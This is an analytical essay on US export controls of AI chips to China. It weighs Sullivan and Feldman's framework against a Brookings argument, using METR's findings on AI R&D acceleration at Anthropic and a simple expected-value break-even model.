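Sullivan treats the speed of AI progress as uncertain. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, but not an inevitability. He admitted that he finds it hard to picture AI systems improving themselves without limit. In 2026, he told The Wire China that the controls had given the United States a huge advantage in compute, but that the story of whether this would become a lasting advantage in AI was "yet to be fully written".

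The essay advises officials to choose the world they think most likely, then check how badly each policy would fail in the others and whether they could reverse it. This favours caution about selling chips, because Washington can lift a ban but cannot recall H200s from Chinese data centres. A ban is not fully reversible either, because lost customers may not come back. When Washington offered the H20 and H200, Beijing refused to let companies buy them freely.

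### The case for looser controls

A February 2026 Brookings commentary used Sullivan and Feldman's framework to reach the opposite conclusion from Sullivan, who had called Trump's decision to sell the H200 "nuts". It argued that such alarm depends on superintelligence being close. If it is, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, and a blockade makes sense. But if scaling has stopped producing dramatic gains, most progress will come from useful applications, and American companies lose the top end of the world's largest chip market for little in return.

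This reading leaves out part of the framework, since Sullivan and Feldman think controls remain valuable even without superintelligence if catching up is hard. Brookings therefore also needs to show that catching up is easy. It points out that Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips and that the model codes about as well as American ones. It also cites analysts who think language models have become commodities, which customers choose by price and convenience. GLM-5 is a fair example of what Chinese engineers can do, but one good model does not show that China can make enough chips to train and run many such models.

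The claim that AI progress has levelled off is now out of date, and it was already doubtful when Brookings published it. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated could complete programming tasks that take a person about 12 hours. That was twice the figure for the best model of two months earlier, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, so this one result could not show how fast AI was improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at longer trends and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

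The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they found that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about that.

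Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The remaining evidence is still enough to reject a plateau in AI progress, so anyone who wants looser export controls now needs an argument that doesn't depend on one.

### Whether faster progress vindicates the controls

The theory behind the controls was that more compute produces better AI. METR, however, was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI helping with the research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

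Chips still matter despite that finding. Training compute was still growing, only no faster than before, and AI systems that help with research need chips to run on. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz estimates that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the compute an outside user has. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since the company's progress only doubled, either the staff exaggerated or something held the research back. That could have been a shortage of chips for experiments, though METR did not identify it as a serious limit.

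Knowledge also speeds up research, and it can spread without any transfer of chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions partly by saying that a full account risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Export controls on hardware would not keep that roadmap from a Chinese laboratory.

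Faster AI progress does not by itself make an advantage in chips worth more. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute trails by just under eight months. If the pace of progress doubles in both countries, effective compute grows 144-fold a year (12 × 12), and the same country trails by just under four months. Each month now brings twice as much progress, so the difference between the two countries' best models stays the same.

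The leader's advantage grows if only the leader speeds up. Suppose China starts eight months behind and American progress doubles in pace, but Chinese progress does not because China lacks the chips to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers. After a year, the United States has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and China has made 12, so the gap has grown from eight months of progress at that rate to 20. The usual measure, which is how long ago American models were at China's current level, would rise only from eight months to ten, because the United States passed that level two months into the year.

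Biden's advisers were counting on a lead that builds on itself in this way. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether Chinese companies are speeding up as well. If they are, perhaps by using American models or copying American methods, faster progress does little to strengthen the case for controls.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose someone thinks the chance of fast progress is p, and that tight controls would be better than looser ones by B if progress is fast and worse by C if it is slow. The expected gain from tight controls is then pB − (1 − p)C, so supporting them makes sense when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

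If B = 5 and C = 1 (invented numbers in arbitrary units), tight controls are worthwhile when the chance of fast progress exceeds 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 per cent. Two people who both understand chips could therefore disagree about the controls. Someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent should support them, even though they see an 80 per cent chance of regretting it, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should oppose them.

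People who agree about the speed of AI can also disagree, because the threshold depends on B and C. These values are invented too:

| Assumption | B | C | Tight controls pay if the chance of fast progress exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| China gets many of the chips anyway | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Lost sales and retaliation cost more | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| An American lead brings no benefit | 0 | 1 | Never |

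METR's findings raise p, but they provide much less evidence about B. Brookings could therefore accept them and still favour looser controls if it thinks B is small because Chinese companies will catch up easily. It would then have to rely on its evidence about Chinese chips and models, which is weaker than its original argument required.

Lost sales cost little for now, since Nvidia can sell the same chips to other customers. Retaliation is a bigger worry, as the rare-earth shortage of 2025 showed. But Sullivan and Feldman expect controls to help even when AI progress is slow, if catching up is hard. Tight controls would then bring some benefit whether progress is fast or slow, and the speed would affect only how much.

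Trump's statements imply a large B. In September he dismissed calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. This view is hard to reconcile with approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, unless he thinks those chips will make little difference or that refusing to sell them would have large downsides.

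### Using a lead well

Sullivan shares Buchanan's worry that other countries' armed forces will make better use of AI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States was ahead in building AI, but that the Pentagon's culture and bureaucracy had left it behind in using AI for national security.

Time also matters for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used it to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow the improvement of their models and make "wise use of the time we gain". A lead over China would make that easier, because American companies could slow down for a few months without losing first place. But the lead would help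 safety only if the companies chose to slow down, and Trump has said he does not want them to.

### Racing and the prospects for a deal

Chip controls may also speed up the race that makes slowing down difficult. Sullivan and Feldman accept that Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is moving and how hard catching up will be. A Chinese leader who sees Washington treat AI chips as a decisive weapon has reason to spend more on AI and to distrust proposals for restraint. When Amodei paired his call for a slowdown with a call for stronger chip controls, Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Global Times would probably have criticised almost any American proposal of this kind, but the suspicion is easy to understand. An agreement to stop at present levels would leave China permanently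 behind, and one that let China catch up would require Washington to give up the lead it had worked for.

Sullivan and Feldman come close to conceding this. They think a mutual agreement to limit AI would be more feasible if breakthroughs were easy to copy, since both governments would then fear that terrorists and rogue states could get them too. They think an agreement would be fragile if breakthroughs were hard to copy, and successful export controls make copying harder.

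Still, the controls have not ended all cooperation. In November 2024, two years after they began, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called that "the lowest of low hanging fruit", and it still took a year to negotiate, so it is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to limit AI itself. Amodei would answer that American companies cannot safely slow down if China is close behind and refuses to slow down too. He called this the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. He may be right, but his company gains from the controls he recommends.

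The harm from any extra racing that the controls cause should be subtracted from B. If a lead is worth 5 but the extra racing does 4 units of harm, B falls to 1, and with C = 1 tight controls are justified only if the chance of fast progress exceeds 50 per cent. If the harm from racing exceeds the value of the lead, tight controls are not justified however likely fast progress is.

### Doubts about an American lead

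Sullivan and Feldman count American leadership in AI as a gain, provided the United States manages the risks. Someone who thinks American companies are likely to lose control of a superintelligent system may put B close to zero, or below zero if a larger lead makes those companies more reckless. Evidence of faster progress would then make the controls look worse to that person, because it suggests the danger is closer.

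Such a person might still support the controls if they slowed AI development as a whole. But while factories cannot meet demand, most of the chips China doesn't get go to American companies and their allies, so the world trains and runs about as much AI as before. To slow AI development as a whole, governments would also have to limit how much compute the leading American companies use.
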